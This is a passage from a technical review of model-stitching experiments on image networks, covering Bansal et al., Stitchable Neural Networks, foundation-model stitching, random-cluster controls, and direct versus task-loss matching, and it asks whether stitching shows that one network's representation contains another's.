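Baker and colleagues draw similar distinctions between carrying information, being useful for a goal, having a usable format and being used. They call information useful when it is relevant to the system's goals, so information can be easy to decode and still useless, like the texture of a maze's walls to a rat looking for food. They have no separate category for information that has a feature of its own. The closest notion in their review is "disentangled" representation, a term they say researchers use for several things.

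A network can use information that is spread across many directions, so use alone doesn't imply a separate feature. Strict concept inclusion requires that, for every concept the smaller network uses, both networks represent it as a separate feature and use it.

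## Stitching experiments between trained image networks

Much of the early support for the idea that better networks contain weaker ones came from experiments that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. They found that a strong network's layers could replace a weak network's layers and even improve the weak network, while a weak network's layers made a strong one worse. Later studies of larger networks had mixed results. In one, stitching in the opposite direction worked better, and in another, the better direction depended on how the experimenters trained the stitcher.

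### More data, more training and more width

For most of these experiments, Bansal and colleagues used ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They cut the networks between blocks of layers and inserted a 1 × 1 convolution. If $z_p$ is the list of the source's channel values at position $p$ of the image, the stitcher passes on

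$$z'_p = W z_p + b$$

with the same matrix $W$ at every position. $W$ has one row per receiver channel and one column per source channel, so it can join networks of different widths. Letting the stitcher look at a 9 × 9 patch instead of a single position made little difference to the error.

Stitching together two networks that differed only in their starting weights gave a penalty of at most about 3 points, wherever the cut was. Bansal and colleagues then made one network better than another in three ways. They trained sources on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images and stitched each into a receiver trained on 10,000. They took sources after 40, 80 and 160 epochs (passes through the training set) and stitched them into a receiver from epoch 80. Finally, they used networks with 0.25, 1 and 2 times the usual number of channels.

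In all three tests the better source improved the receiver, so the penalty was negative. In the width test, the paper reports that stitching improved accuracy only from wide networks to narrow ones. It plots the penalties as curves and doesn't give the size of the gains in the text.

These experiments change one thing at a time, which makes them easier to interpret than Almudévar and Ortega's pooled layer pairs. But the data and training-time tests keep the receiver fixed and change only the source. They include 25,000 → 10,000 but not 10,000 → 25,000, so they compare good sources with bad ones rather than the two directions for one pair. Of the three tests, only the width test has a result for both directions.

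The sources trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images all did about equally well at the first few cuts, but their results differed more in the middle of the network. Bansal and colleagues also trained about half of a network's layers, at the bottom and the top, on just 5,000 images, then froze those layers and trained the rest on the full dataset. This network came within 2 or 3 points of one trained normally, which suggests that the middle layers benefit most from extra data.

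Stitching at early cuts works well even when the source network is poor. The untrained control had a high penalty at deep cuts but a low one at the earliest cuts, presumably because a few random layers still preserve most of the picture. Bansal and colleagues also trained networks on worse labels, including one that learned only to tell animals from objects and others whose labels were 10%, 50% or 100% random. Except in the network with entirely random labels, the first half of the layers worked about as well in a normal ten-class receiver as the receiver's own. So weak → strong stitching also works for early layers, and any asymmetry that needs explaining is in the middle and late layers.

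Bansal and colleagues stress that theory did not guarantee these results. A better network could have learned features that the weaker network's upper layers couldn't use, and long training could have moved a network's representations so far from its early ones that stitching failed. This is a good argument for cuts in the middle of a network, where many of the receiver's layers must still process the stitched signal. It is weaker near the output, where the receiver only has to separate ten classes and the stitcher is trained on the labels. Suppose the source has a channel for furry ears and the receiver has one for whiskers. The stitcher can feed the ear signal into the whisker channel, and the receiver will still classify the image as a cat. The penalty would be low even though neither network had the other's feature.

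### An experiment in which small → large won

In *Stitchable Neural Networks*, Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2023) stitched together networks of different sizes to build a single system that could run faster or more accurately depending on the device. Their main example used the tiny, small and base versions of DeiT, which have 5.7, 22 and 87 million parameters. DeiT is a family of vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process a list of numbers for each patch.

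Stitching from small to large gave better accuracy than stitching from large to small for most of the hybrids. Large-to-small stitching was also less stable, especially between the small and base versions. The 2021 width experiment measured something different, which may be why its result seems to contradict this one.

The first difference is the objective. A stitching penalty compares the hybrid with its own receiver, whereas Pan and colleagues wanted the best accuracy for a given amount of computation. Their published accuracies for small → large hybrids make it possible to work out the gap to the receiver as well:

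| Source → receiver | Source blocks + receiver blocks | Hybrid's accuracy | Receiver's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny → small | 9 + 3 | 72.6% | 79.5% | 6.9 |
| tiny → small | 6 + 6 | 76.5% | 79.5% | 3.0 |
| tiny → small | 3 + 9 | 78.2% | 79.5% | 1.3 |
| small → base | 9 + 3 | 80.0% | 81.9% | 1.9 |
| small → base | 6 + 6 | 81.5% | 81.9% | 0.4 |
| small → base | 3 + 9 | 82.0% | 81.9% | −0.1 |

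In five of the six hybrids, the smaller network's layers made the larger network perform worse, as in the 2021 experiments. A base → small hybrid with 80% accuracy would be less accurate than the 81.5% hybrid in the table, but half a point more accurate than its own receiver. A small → large hybrid can therefore have higher accuracy than a large → small hybrid even when its penalty is worse.

Accuracy in the table also rises with the number of blocks taken from the larger network. If the cut comes after the third of twelve blocks, a small → base hybrid has nine large blocks and a base → small hybrid has only three, so comparing the two directions at the same cut favours small → large. Comparing them at equal computation removes this imbalance but puts the cuts at different depths. With nine large blocks, the small → base cut comes after block 3 and the base → small cut after block 9. Since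 early cuts are easier, one would expect small → large to do well at high computation and large → small to do relatively better at low computation.

The third difference is fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues froze both networks, so the source's representations had to contain what the receiver needed, since the receiver couldn't adapt. Pan and colleagues set the initial stitchers by linear regression on 100 images, then trained all the weights for 50 epochs, picking a hybrid at random at each step and using a separate strong network as a teacher. When they trained only the stitchers, only some hybrids did well. They also trained some of the hybrid architectures from scratch. One with nine tiny blocks followed by three small ones reached 75.9%, compared with 72.6% when it was made by joining the pretrained networks. A hybrid can therefore do well without inheriting anything from either network,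 so its accuracy after full training doesn't show that their original representations were compatible.

Pan and colleagues attribute the result to width. Large → small stitching maps the activations to fewer dimensions, which loses information and goes against the usual practice of making networks wider as they get deeper. That may explain why such hybrids perform worse than the large network, but not why one would perform worse than the small network, whose own layers are no wider than the hybrid's.

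The same group soon found that small → large stitching wasn't always best. In *Stitched ViTs are Flexible Vision Backbones*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023) joined small and large versions of a newer family, DeiT3, and tested them on labelling every pixel of a scene, scored by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. A small → large hybrid scored 45.2 with 143 billion operations per image, while the small network trained alone scored 45.5 with 32 billion. When they also allowed large → small stitching and round trips from the small network to the large one and back, the score at 61 billion operations rose from 41.5 to 43.3, but at the full 363 billion it fell from 51.6 to 50.5. This fits the expectation about easy cuts, although the round trips and the larger number of hybrids trained together could also have caused it.

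### Stitching foundation models in both directions

*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, a more recent paper, returned to frozen networks. It used four vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge datasets for general use. CLIP and SigLIP2 learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. All four are 24-layer transformers of similar size, so differences between stitching directions can't come from one network being much larger.

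The main task was to sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. None of the four networks had trained for this task, so each needed a new linear classifier on top. With the rest of each network frozen, accuracy was 46.7% for DINOv2, 53.5% for SigLIP2, 46.4% for CLIP and 50.0% for DINOv3. The default stitcher was a small two-layer network, which can compute functions that an affine map cannot.

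This stitcher can learn a good part of the task by itself. The study measured how much with a control called self-stitching, which puts the same stitcher between the lower and upper layers of a single network. In DINOv2, a stitcher after layer 22 raised accuracy from 46.7% to 69.9%. The fair comparison for a stitched pair is therefore the self-stitched receiver. The table combines the study's results for stitches after layer 22, with the self-stitched networks on the diagonal:

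| Source ↓ / receiver → | CLIP | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.7% | 64.0% | not reported | 62.9% |
| DINOv2 | 71.9% | 69.9% | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| DINOv3 | not reported | 72.0% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| SigLIP2 | 71.9% | 72.2% | 69.3% | 68.9% |

CLIP and DINOv2 show a large asymmetry. DINOv2 → CLIP beats the self-stitched CLIP by 11.2 points, while CLIP → DINOv2 falls 5.9 points short of the self-stitched DINOv2. CLIP and SigLIP2 show the same pattern. DINOv2 and SigLIP2 work well in both directions, and each hybrid beats its self-stitched receiver by 2 to 3 points. Differences of that size are not very reliable, because with only 1,612 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

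At shallower cuts, the favoured direction depends on how the experimenters train the stitcher. With the cut after layer 6, training on the labels alone gave 50.7% for SigLIP2 → DINOv2 and 39.4% for DINOv2 → SigLIP2. The study's preferred method first trains the stitcher to reproduce the receiver's final features, then trains it on the labels. This method reversed the order, giving 53.8% and 59.8% respectively. (Two of the paper's tables give 55.8% instead of 59.8%, which doesn't change the order.) The networks, the task and the type of stitcher were the same both times, so the reversal came from the training method.

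The decoder family has a similar effect. After layer 2, a linear stitcher gave 50.3% for SigLIP2 → DINOv2 and 26.1% for DINOv2 → SigLIP2. The two-layer stitcher gave 53.8% and 51.7%, which removed almost all of the gap. Most of what DINOv2 seemed to lack must therefore have been there in a form that the linear stitcher failed to extract. Taken alone, the linear results would look like strong evidence that SigLIP2's representation contains DINOv2's and not the reverse.

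Training can also fail at these depths. Self-stitching DINOv2 after layer 6 gave 41.5%, compared with 46.7% without a stitcher, so a stitcher that copied its input would have done better. The same early layers reached 54.1% when feeding CLIP and 57.8% when feeding DINOv3. DINOv2's early layers must contain what its own later layers need, so a high penalty at a shallow cut may only mean that the training went badly.

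The choice of baseline can change which stitching direction looks better. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* reports that when the stitcher learns only to match features, stitching the weaker source into the stronger receiver works better than the reverse. For stitchers trained on the receiver's final features, DINOv2 → SigLIP2 had the higher accuracy at all six depths. But SigLIP2 is also the better receiver, with 53.5% accuracy on its own compared with DINOv2's 46.7%. Relative to the receiver's own accuracy, SigLIP2 → DINOv2 fell less at four of the six depths. Only this comparison with the receiver bears on containment. *Stitchable Neural Networks* raised the same problem of choosing a baseline.

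### Does a good source explain the asymmetry?

Differences in source strength could explain these asymmetries more simply than inclusion does. A stronger source may make the classes easier to tell apart than a weaker one does, which would help any receiver, whatever features it had learned. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* explains the CLIP results this way, suggesting that CLIP discards information that the task needs and that a stronger receiver can't recover.

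The results after layer 22 fit this explanation well. In the table, changing only the receiver never shifts accuracy by more than 3.4 points, while replacing CLIP with another source raises it by 6 to 11 points for every receiver tested with both sources. If success depended on whether the source contained the receiver's particular features, the choice of receiver would probably matter more. However, only two of the receiver's 24 layers remain after layer 22, so the receiver has little chance to affect the result.

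"Stronger" has to describe the layer, not the whole network. CLIP's accuracy with a linear classifier was only 0.3 points below DINOv2's, or about five test images, yet its late layers were poor sources. Its early layers were not: after layer 6, CLIP → DINOv2 reached 53.1%, well above the 41.5% for the self-stitched DINOv2. Similarly, the 2021 network trained only to separate animals from objects could not have sorted images into the ten classes, yet its early layers were good sources.

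The stitched networks also did better on images that suited their source than on images that suited their target. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* tests this on the images that exactly one of the two self-stitched networks got right. On the satellite images, SigLIP2 → DINOv2 was right on 78% of those that only self-stitched SigLIP2 got right and on 48% of those that only self-stitched DINOv2 got right. With DINOv2 as the source, the figures were 52% and 71%.

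The study concludes that both hybrids followed DINOv2, the stronger network, on photographs of butterflies and moths, even when DINOv2 was the receiver. The counts don't really support this for the SigLIP2 → DINOv2 hybrid, which was right on 72% of the images that only DINOv2 got right and 72% of those that only SigLIP2 got right. It agreed with DINOv2 more often only because DINOv2 was right more often. But this result doesn't show that the source alone determined the hybrid's answers either, so the receiver (or the training of the stitcher) must have some influence.

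Another line of evidence comes from Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, who developed a method for choosing where to join two networks. They adopted small → large stitching because of the results in *Stitchable Neural Networks* and did not compare the directions again, so their work adds no independent evidence about which one is better. Their method goes like this:

1. After every block of each network, train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the image's class.
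2. For each possible cut, compare the class probabilities from the source's probe with those from the receiver's probe. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.
3. Divide by how much the receiver's own probabilities change over its next block, on the theory that a block that changes a lot can absorb a mismatch.
4. Choose cuts with low scores, then fine-tune the hybrids for 50 epochs.

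With $P_i$ for the source's probe after block $i$, $Q_j$ for the receiver's probe after block $j$, and bars for averages over images, the score is

$$\Gamma(i,j) = \frac{\overline{D_{KL}(P_i \,\|\, Q_j)}}{\overline{D_{KL}(Q_j \,\|\, Q_{j+1})}}$$

The score compares only class predictions, not other respects in which the two representations might match, but it still led to good cuts. Sanyal and colleagues tested it on Swin, another family of vision transformers, and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against computation. Their method scored 0.895, compared with 0.812 for choosing cuts by CKA and 0.835 for the rules in *Stitchable Neural Networks*, which it beat by up to 1.21 percentage points of accuracy at equal computation. If matching class predictions is a better guide to stitching than matching the geometry of the representations, that supports the simpler explanation. The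 support is limited, though, because choosing cuts by cross-entropy, which also depends on the classes, scored only 0.802. The fine-tuning also makes it hard to say how compatible the original networks were.

Source quality explains less at shallow and middle cuts. Bansal and colleagues point out that a linear classifier usually does worse on an early layer of a good network than on a late layer of a bad one. The classes are not yet easy to separate in early layers, so the receiver's upper layers have to separate them, which they can do only if the stitcher's output is in a form they can process. The foundation models show this too. After layer 6, DINOv2's accuracy as a source ranged from 41.5% to 59.8% depending on the receiver, a much wider range than after layer 22, though some of the variation probably reflects failed training. The improvements that Bansal and colleagues found in the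 middle of their networks are therefore better evidence of shared features than improvements near the output.

Even there, stitching misses any feature that the task doesn't need. This is a drawback for testing concept inclusion, though Bansal and colleagues count it as an advantage over CKA, since adding 1,000 random numbers to a representation would lower its CKA but wouldn't stop it from stitching.

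Comparing networks that perform equally well can help separate inclusion from source quality. If source quality causes the asymmetry, it should disappear when the two sources are equally good. This fits the CIFAR-10 results of Bansal and colleagues, who stitched networks trained with labels to networks trained mostly without them. Both directions worked, with penalties in the same range as for two networks with different starting weights. DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which were about equally good sources after layer 22, also worked both ways. But the networks in each pair were the same size, and networks that had learned the same features would give the same result. A more informative test would give a narrow network enough extra training data to match a wide one's accuracy, then stitch the pair both ways at a middle layer. If wide → narrow still worked better, source quality alone would be a poor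 explanation.

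## Control experiments: stitching that succeeds between unlike networks

A low stitching penalty is good evidence of shared concepts only if networks with different concepts reliably fail to stitch. Several groups have tested this by joining layers or networks that should have been incompatible, and many of the hybrids worked. For example, a network trained to recognise bird songs could use the layers of a network trained on photographs, and an ImageNet classifier could use clusters of random numbers.

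### Late layers into early positions

Hernandez and colleagues, in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets, with 10 to 18 layers each, on CIFAR-10. For all 256 ordered pairs, they stitched every block of the source into every block of the receiver. Accuracy was near 90% whenever the source layer was at least as deep as the receiver layer, measured as a fraction of each network's length. They had expected each source layer to fit just one or two receiver layers at about the same depth. Stitching an early layer into a later position worked poorly. They found the same pattern between networks of 18 and 34 layers, in both directions.

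A simple containment reading predicts the opposite. An early layer contains all the information in the late layers computed from it, so stitching from early to late should work, and stitching from late to early should fail wherever the late layers have discarded information.

Late → early stitching can succeed even though the late layer has less information, because the receiver only has to name one of ten classes. A late layer may have lost a ship's colour or position, but a linear map can still read the class from it. The stitcher can turn the class into any early-layer pattern that the rest of the receiver classifies as a ship, without recreating the lost details. So the late layer contains the early layer's information about the class, but not its other information about the image. Early → late stitching probably fails because a single convolution can't compute what the skipped layers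 compute. Stitching therefore works better from the layer where the class is easier to read, which here is the layer with less information overall.

Hernandez and colleagues mention this explanation but lean towards another, which they call hacking, where the stitcher finds unrealistic activations that happen to make the receiver give the right answer. They tested this by training other stitchers to copy the receiver's normal activations. The stitchers trained on the task usually produced activations further from the normal ones than the copying stitchers did, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than the researchers had hoped, so they called the result inconclusive. The stitcher's capacity doesn't explain the pattern, because accuracy was low with untrained networks except at a few cuts near the ends.

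Resizing might also have explained why distant layers can be stitched. ResNet activations shrink in height and width through the network, so late-to-early stitchers have to enlarge them, which loses nothing, and early-to-late stitchers have to shrink them, which can lose information. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) built a ResNet whose activations stay the same size throughout, and its distant layers could still be stitched.

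The depth effect can bias comparisons between large and small networks. Suppose a 12-block network and a 24-block network are both cut after block 6. The cut is halfway through the small network but only a quarter of the way through the large one. Stitching from small to large therefore goes from a later relative depth to an earlier one, and would look better for that reason alone.

### Networks that use different cues

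In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained networks so that they knew which cue each one used. They gave each digit in MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, its own background colour, so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on. A network can classify these images by shape or by colour. To control which it used, they trained a "shape" network on digits with random backgrounds, a "colour" network on similar images with the background colour as the label, and a "patch" network on plain colours with no digits. They then trained and tested the stitchers on images in which digit and colour agreed. The table gives accuracies with the cut before the first residual block.

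| Network | Alone | Network → shape | Shape → network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Patch | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

A network made by stitching the colour network's lower layers to the shape network's upper layers performed better than the intact shape network. The colour and shape networks are therefore fully compatible by the usual criterion, although one learned to classify by colour and the other by shape.

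The last row shows gains in both directions. This is a contradiction only if a gain means that the source is the better network overall, since each network would then have to be better than the other. Smith and colleagues do call it a contradiction. Much of the gain also has other causes. Stitching the shape network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the stitcher accounts for most of the improvement to 99.9%. The patch network's low score on its own is also unsurprising, because it had never seen a digit.

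A more serious objection is that the colour network's lower layers might pass on the shape of the digit without using it. Smith and colleagues therefore repeated the test without digits in the images. They stitched the lower layers of the patch network, which had never been trained on digits, into a classifier trained only on greyscale digits, and trained and tested the stitcher on colour patches. The hybrid identified the colour of 100% of the patches correctly at every cut, while the intact receiver classified 99.0% of its own digits correctly.

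They also stitched a digit classifier into itself after shifting the labels by one, so that the correct answer for a picture of a 0 was "1". The classifier must represent 0s and 1s differently to tell them apart. Yet the stitcher could map one onto the other and match the original accuracy at later cuts, though some accuracy was lost at early cuts.

The results were similar with ResNet-50, a larger network. One pair joined a standard ImageNet classifier, which tends to rely on texture, to a classifier trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the dataset in which local texture doesn't predict the class. Another joined an ImageNet classifier to a network that recognises ten kinds of birdsong from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. The final column gives the accuracy a hybrid had to match.

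| Source → receiver | Test inputs | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before classifier | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | photographs | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | stylised images | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet → birdsong | photographs, 10 classes | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Noise → ImageNet | random clusters | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

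The benchmark is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except for the Stylized network. Its benchmark is the 60.2% it gets on ordinary photographs, which is higher than the 56.2% it gets on stylised images. This is a demanding standard. Bansal and colleagues set their baseline at the receiver's accuracy on the source's images. With that baseline, the ImageNet receiver would have had to beat only about 7% on stylised images, and Stylized → ImageNet would have passed at every cut.

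In the Stylized pair, the stitching scores mainly reflect how well each source network could already do its own task. ImageNet → Stylized passes at most cuts and the reverse fails at all of them. People take this kind of asymmetry as a sign of containment, which here would mean that the texture-based network has all the shape-based network's features and more. But just before the classifier, each hybrid is close to its source's own accuracy on the same images (74.3% against 76.1% for the ImageNet source, and 49.2% against 56.2% for the Stylized source). Smith and colleagues also suggest that the Stylized network's weak performance explains why Stylized → ImageNet fails.

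With VGG19, an older convolutional architecture, random clusters worked well in the shape network but gave very uneven results in the colour and patch networks. In the worst case, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the stitcher's starting weights.

### Why random clusters can stitch

The most striking case uses random clusters. Smith and colleagues drew one random point for each class, with as many coordinates as the receiver's layer takes as input, and made thousands of samples by adding small random offsets to each point. Calling these samples noise is a little misleading because they carry the labels by construction. For example, every sample near the point for class 7 has the label 7.

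In the notation of the stitching theorem, $H(Y \mid Z_1)$ is about zero, and therefore so is $I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1)$. The theorem predicts that a perfect stitcher exists in this case, and the result is consistent with that. The experiment refutes the further claim that networks which stitch together have similar concepts, because the clusters contain nothing about fur, wheels or edges.

A linear stitcher is enough at the last cut because a linear map can send any set of linearly independent points to any targets. ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations just before its classifier, and 1,000 random points in 2,048 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent. So some matrix sends each class's point to a point that the classifier assigns to that class with high probability. This would work just as well for a trained source whose classes form tight, separate clusters, whatever features it used to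 form them. At early cuts the stitcher has fewer channels and must apply the same matrix at every position, which makes the problem harder.

Smith and colleagues tested this explanation by widening the clusters. With a digit classifier that was 98% accurate on its own, stitched accuracy was 99.7% at a cluster radius of 0.5, 97.3% at 0.9 and 96.0% at 1.0. Changing only how much the clusters overlap can therefore make the stitching penalty negative, zero or positive.

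Smith and colleagues restricted the stitcher further by penalising large weights, but no penalty they tried consistently allowed the colour network to be stitched to itself while preventing colour → shape stitching. With a weak penalty, both were at least 99.9% accurate at every cut. With a penalty ten times stronger, colour → shape stitching did better than self-stitching at four of the six cuts. With an even stronger penalty, both failed at some cuts.

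Stitching from an untrained source would have revealed the problem in some of these experiments. When Smith and colleagues gave colour patches to an untrained ResNet-18 and stitched it into the greyscale digit classifier, it also reached 100%, because colour easily survives a few random layers. The patch network's success therefore didn't depend on anything it had learned. The control is less useful for sources that have learned to separate the classes by unusual means. An untrained network would probably be a poor source for photographs, so the ImageNet → birdsong hybrid would pass the control even though the two networks had learned to recognise different things.

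The problem extends beyond classifiers to autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Smith and colleagues used a stitcher to connect an encoder for pictures of clothing to a decoder for digits. They paired items of clothing with digits, trained the stitcher on the pairs, and got recognisable digits from new pictures of clothes. They judged these results only by eye, and they had chosen the pairing that the stitcher learned.

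Successful stitching on fresh images shows that the source has information about the labels, so Smith and colleagues go too far when they argue that one can draw no meaningful conclusion from whether two networks stitch. The experiments support the source-quality explanation of the width, data and training-time results, at least for late cuts. Random clusters failed in the first blocks of the ImageNet classifier, although Smith and colleagues think they might have worked with longer training.

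### Training on the task or on the activations

All the stitchers in the Smith experiments on classifiers learned from labels. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, had already distinguished this method, which they called task loss matching, from direct matching, in which the stitcher learns to reproduce the receiver's own activations:

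$$\text{task loss: } \min_s \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(h_2(s(Z_1)), Y\big) \qquad \text{direct: } \min_s \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s(Z_1) - Z_2 \rVert^2$$

Here $s$ is the stitcher and $h_2$ is the receiver's top half. In their own version of task loss matching, they usually used the intact receiver's output as the target $Y$ instead of the true label, but they found the choice made little difference. Direct matching is linear decoding followed by a test of whether the receiver can use the prediction.

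Csiszárik and colleagues compared the methods on networks that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Task loss matching achieved nearly perfect relative accuracy on ResNet-20. Direct matching did fairly well at many cuts but very badly at others. They also trained a stitcher on the task, starting from the best direct match. As the hybrid got better at the task, its activations matched the receiver's less closely by both $R^2$ and CKA. $R^2$ was bound to fall because training started from its maximum, but the fall shows that the best-performing activations aren't the ones the receiver normally produces.

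Balogh and Jelasity showed how misleading this can be by applying two sanity checks to ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers they trained on CIFAR-10. Within one network, every layer should be most similar to itself. Between two networks that differ only in their starting weights, each layer should be most similar to the layer at the same position. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer. "Direct matching (accuracy)" scores the stitched network's performance, while "direct matching (fit)" scores how closely the map reproduces the activations.

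| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching (fit) | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

With task loss matching, a layer in a transformer usually looked more similar to some other layer than to itself. Training began from the direct match, which is the identity map when a layer is stitched to itself, so a bad starting point doesn't explain this result. Training on the task moved the stitcher away from the identity map.

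Balogh and Jelasity tested whether stitched activations resemble the receiver's normal ones. For each receiver layer, they trained a detector to distinguish normal activations from those caused by unrelated images, then gave it stitched activations. In most cases with task loss matching, the detectors could tell stitched activations from normal ones, often perfectly, even when the hybrid was very accurate. So these stitchers were mostly producing activations that do not normally occur in the receiver. This is good support for the hacking explanation that Hernandez and colleagues could not confirm. It is also compatible with the explanation based on class information, because the source provides the class and the stitcher encodes it in an abnormal pattern that the receiver happens to classify correctly.

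Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching instead. The detectors flagged its stitched activations as abnormal only when accuracy was low. Direct matching also did well on a separate test, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 across three datasets. This test measures whether a similarity score ranks pairs of representations in the same order as the difference in their linear-probe accuracy. The method's main weakness is on transformers, where it found the correct block out of 12 in the two-network check 11.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing.

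Direct matching has two more drawbacks for directional questions. First, it can't fairly test whether a better network has more accurate versions of the same features. A perfect direct match reproduces the receiver's activations exactly, including the ones that lead to mistakes, so the penalty would be zero rather than negative even if the source had better curve detectors.

The other drawback of direct matching is that it prioritizes reproducing whatever varies most, even if the receiver's later layers don't use it. Csiszárik and colleagues saw this when they limited stitchers to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Stitchers trained on the task did much better than direct matches of the same size, so the directions with the most variance weren't the most useful. A failed direct match could therefore mean only that the source lacks some high-variance activity that doesn't affect the receiver's output.

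Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two representations are *not* functionally similar. If a stitcher can exploit the receiver and still can't do the task, the source must lack information the task needs or hold it in a form that kind of stitcher can't use. This conclusion holds only if the stitcher was trained successfully. Csiszárik and colleagues found that stitchers with random starting weights sometimes got stuck in poor solutions.

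### Testing what the source ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose two repairs. The first, functional latent alignment, is a compromise between the two ways of training a stitcher. It compares the hybrid with the intact receiver at the cut and at later layers, up to the last one before the classifier. If $a_l$ is the receiver's normal activation at layer $l$ and $\hat a_l$ is the hybrid's, the stitcher minimises

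$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{l} c_l \, \frac{\lVert \hat a_l - a_l \rVert}{\lVert a_l \rVert}$$

where the weights $c_l$ add up to 1 and are equal by default. A mismatch at the cut matters less if the later layers ignore it, and the stitcher gets no credit for reaching the right answer by an abnormal route.

Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images to which they had added coloured pixels that gave away the class. The network relied on the pixels so heavily that it did little better than chance without them. They then stitched it into an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, using images with the pixels. The two networks looked very similar at deep layers with every method of training the stitch, even direct matching and functional latent alignment. If one network separates the classes by pixel and the other by the object's appearance, a stitch can still reproduce the receiver's activations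 quite well by mapping one set of clusters to the other, as long as the pixel and the object always indicate the same class.

The second repair, invariance-aware stitching, breaks that link by using images that the source can't tell apart:

1. Take a training image $x$ and record the source's activations at the cut.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it, over 200 steps, until it produces almost the same activations in the source. Call the result $x'$.
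3. Train the stitcher on $x'$ instead of $x$, with the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target.
4. Test the hybrid on ordinary images.

Suppose the source responds only to the coloured pixel. Then $x'$ needs the right pixel but can be noise everywhere else, and the receiver, which detects animals and vehicles, will respond quite differently to $x'$ and $x$. The stitcher learns the wrong targets, and the hybrid fails on real images. If the source captures everything the receiver responds to, the receiver will respond to $x'$ and $x$ in the same way, and the stitcher will learn the right map.

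This is closely related to containment. The source determines the receiver's representation exactly when any two inputs with the same representation in the source also have the same representation in the receiver. With the nested toy classifiers, the large network would pass as a source for the small one, because $x'$ would have to keep both height and width. The small network would fail as a source for the large one, because $x'$ could be any colour. The method could therefore test directional claims, although Athanasiadis and colleagues present it as a measure of similarity rather than containment.

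The method needs the receiver's response as a target, so it does nothing for stitchers trained on true labels. With the other training methods, it did well in three tests:

- **Different cues.** Athanasiadis and colleagues compared four sources for the same CIFAR-10 receiver: the receiver itself, a network with different starting weights, one trained mostly without labels, and the one that relied on coloured pixels. Similarity fell more steeply with depth for each source in turn, and for the pixel network it soon dropped to chance.
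- **Cues that neither network had seen.** They stitched a network trained on ten ImageNet classes into the CIFAR-10 receiver and added class-coded pixels to the stitching images. Ordinary stitchers learned to use the pixels, so the hybrid agreed less with the receiver when the pixels were swapped between classes. With invariance-aware stitching this effect was much smaller, and often close to zero.
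- **Robust and ordinary networks.** Robust networks learn from images that someone has altered to fool them. On unaltered images, ordinary stitching made robust and non-robust networks look alike, while invariance-aware stitching showed differences between them. Pairs of robust networks were the most similar.

The pattern held for other convolutional networks, for transformers and for higher-resolution images, but no training method was best in every case. In transformers, training on the receiver's outputs tended to give the highest similarity but made the stitcher more likely to exploit the added pixels. This method also failed a basic check on the largest transformer, where it didn't recover the identity map when the network was stitched to itself.

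How much a failure on noise-like images matters is debatable. Two networks might agree on every photograph and differ only on patterns that no camera would produce, and one could reasonably say that they have the same concepts of everyday objects. How networks respond to such patterns may partly explain both the lower similarity between networks with different starting weights and the higher similarity between robust networks. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent measure of true similarity exists to settle which method is right.

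Passing the test wouldn't establish concept inclusion either, because the rival large classifier, which tracks area and aspect ratio instead of height and width, would pass too. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and their main experiments paired networks with the same architecture, so we don't yet know whether large → small does better than small → large on this test.

### Controls for a directional claim

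These experiments suggest a minimum set of controls for any claim that one network's representation contains another's because stitching works better in one direction:

1. **Match the conditions.** Run both directions on the same images and cut both networks at the same relative depth. Compare each hybrid with its own receiver, and report what guessing would score. When Csiszárik and colleagues stitched an ImageNet network into one that labels 40 attributes of faces, the hybrid kept 97% of the receiver's accuracy at the deepest cut, but always guessing the commoner answer would have kept 88%.
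2. **Self-stitch each receiver.** Any gain from putting the same stitcher inside the intact receiver is due to the stitcher and not the source.
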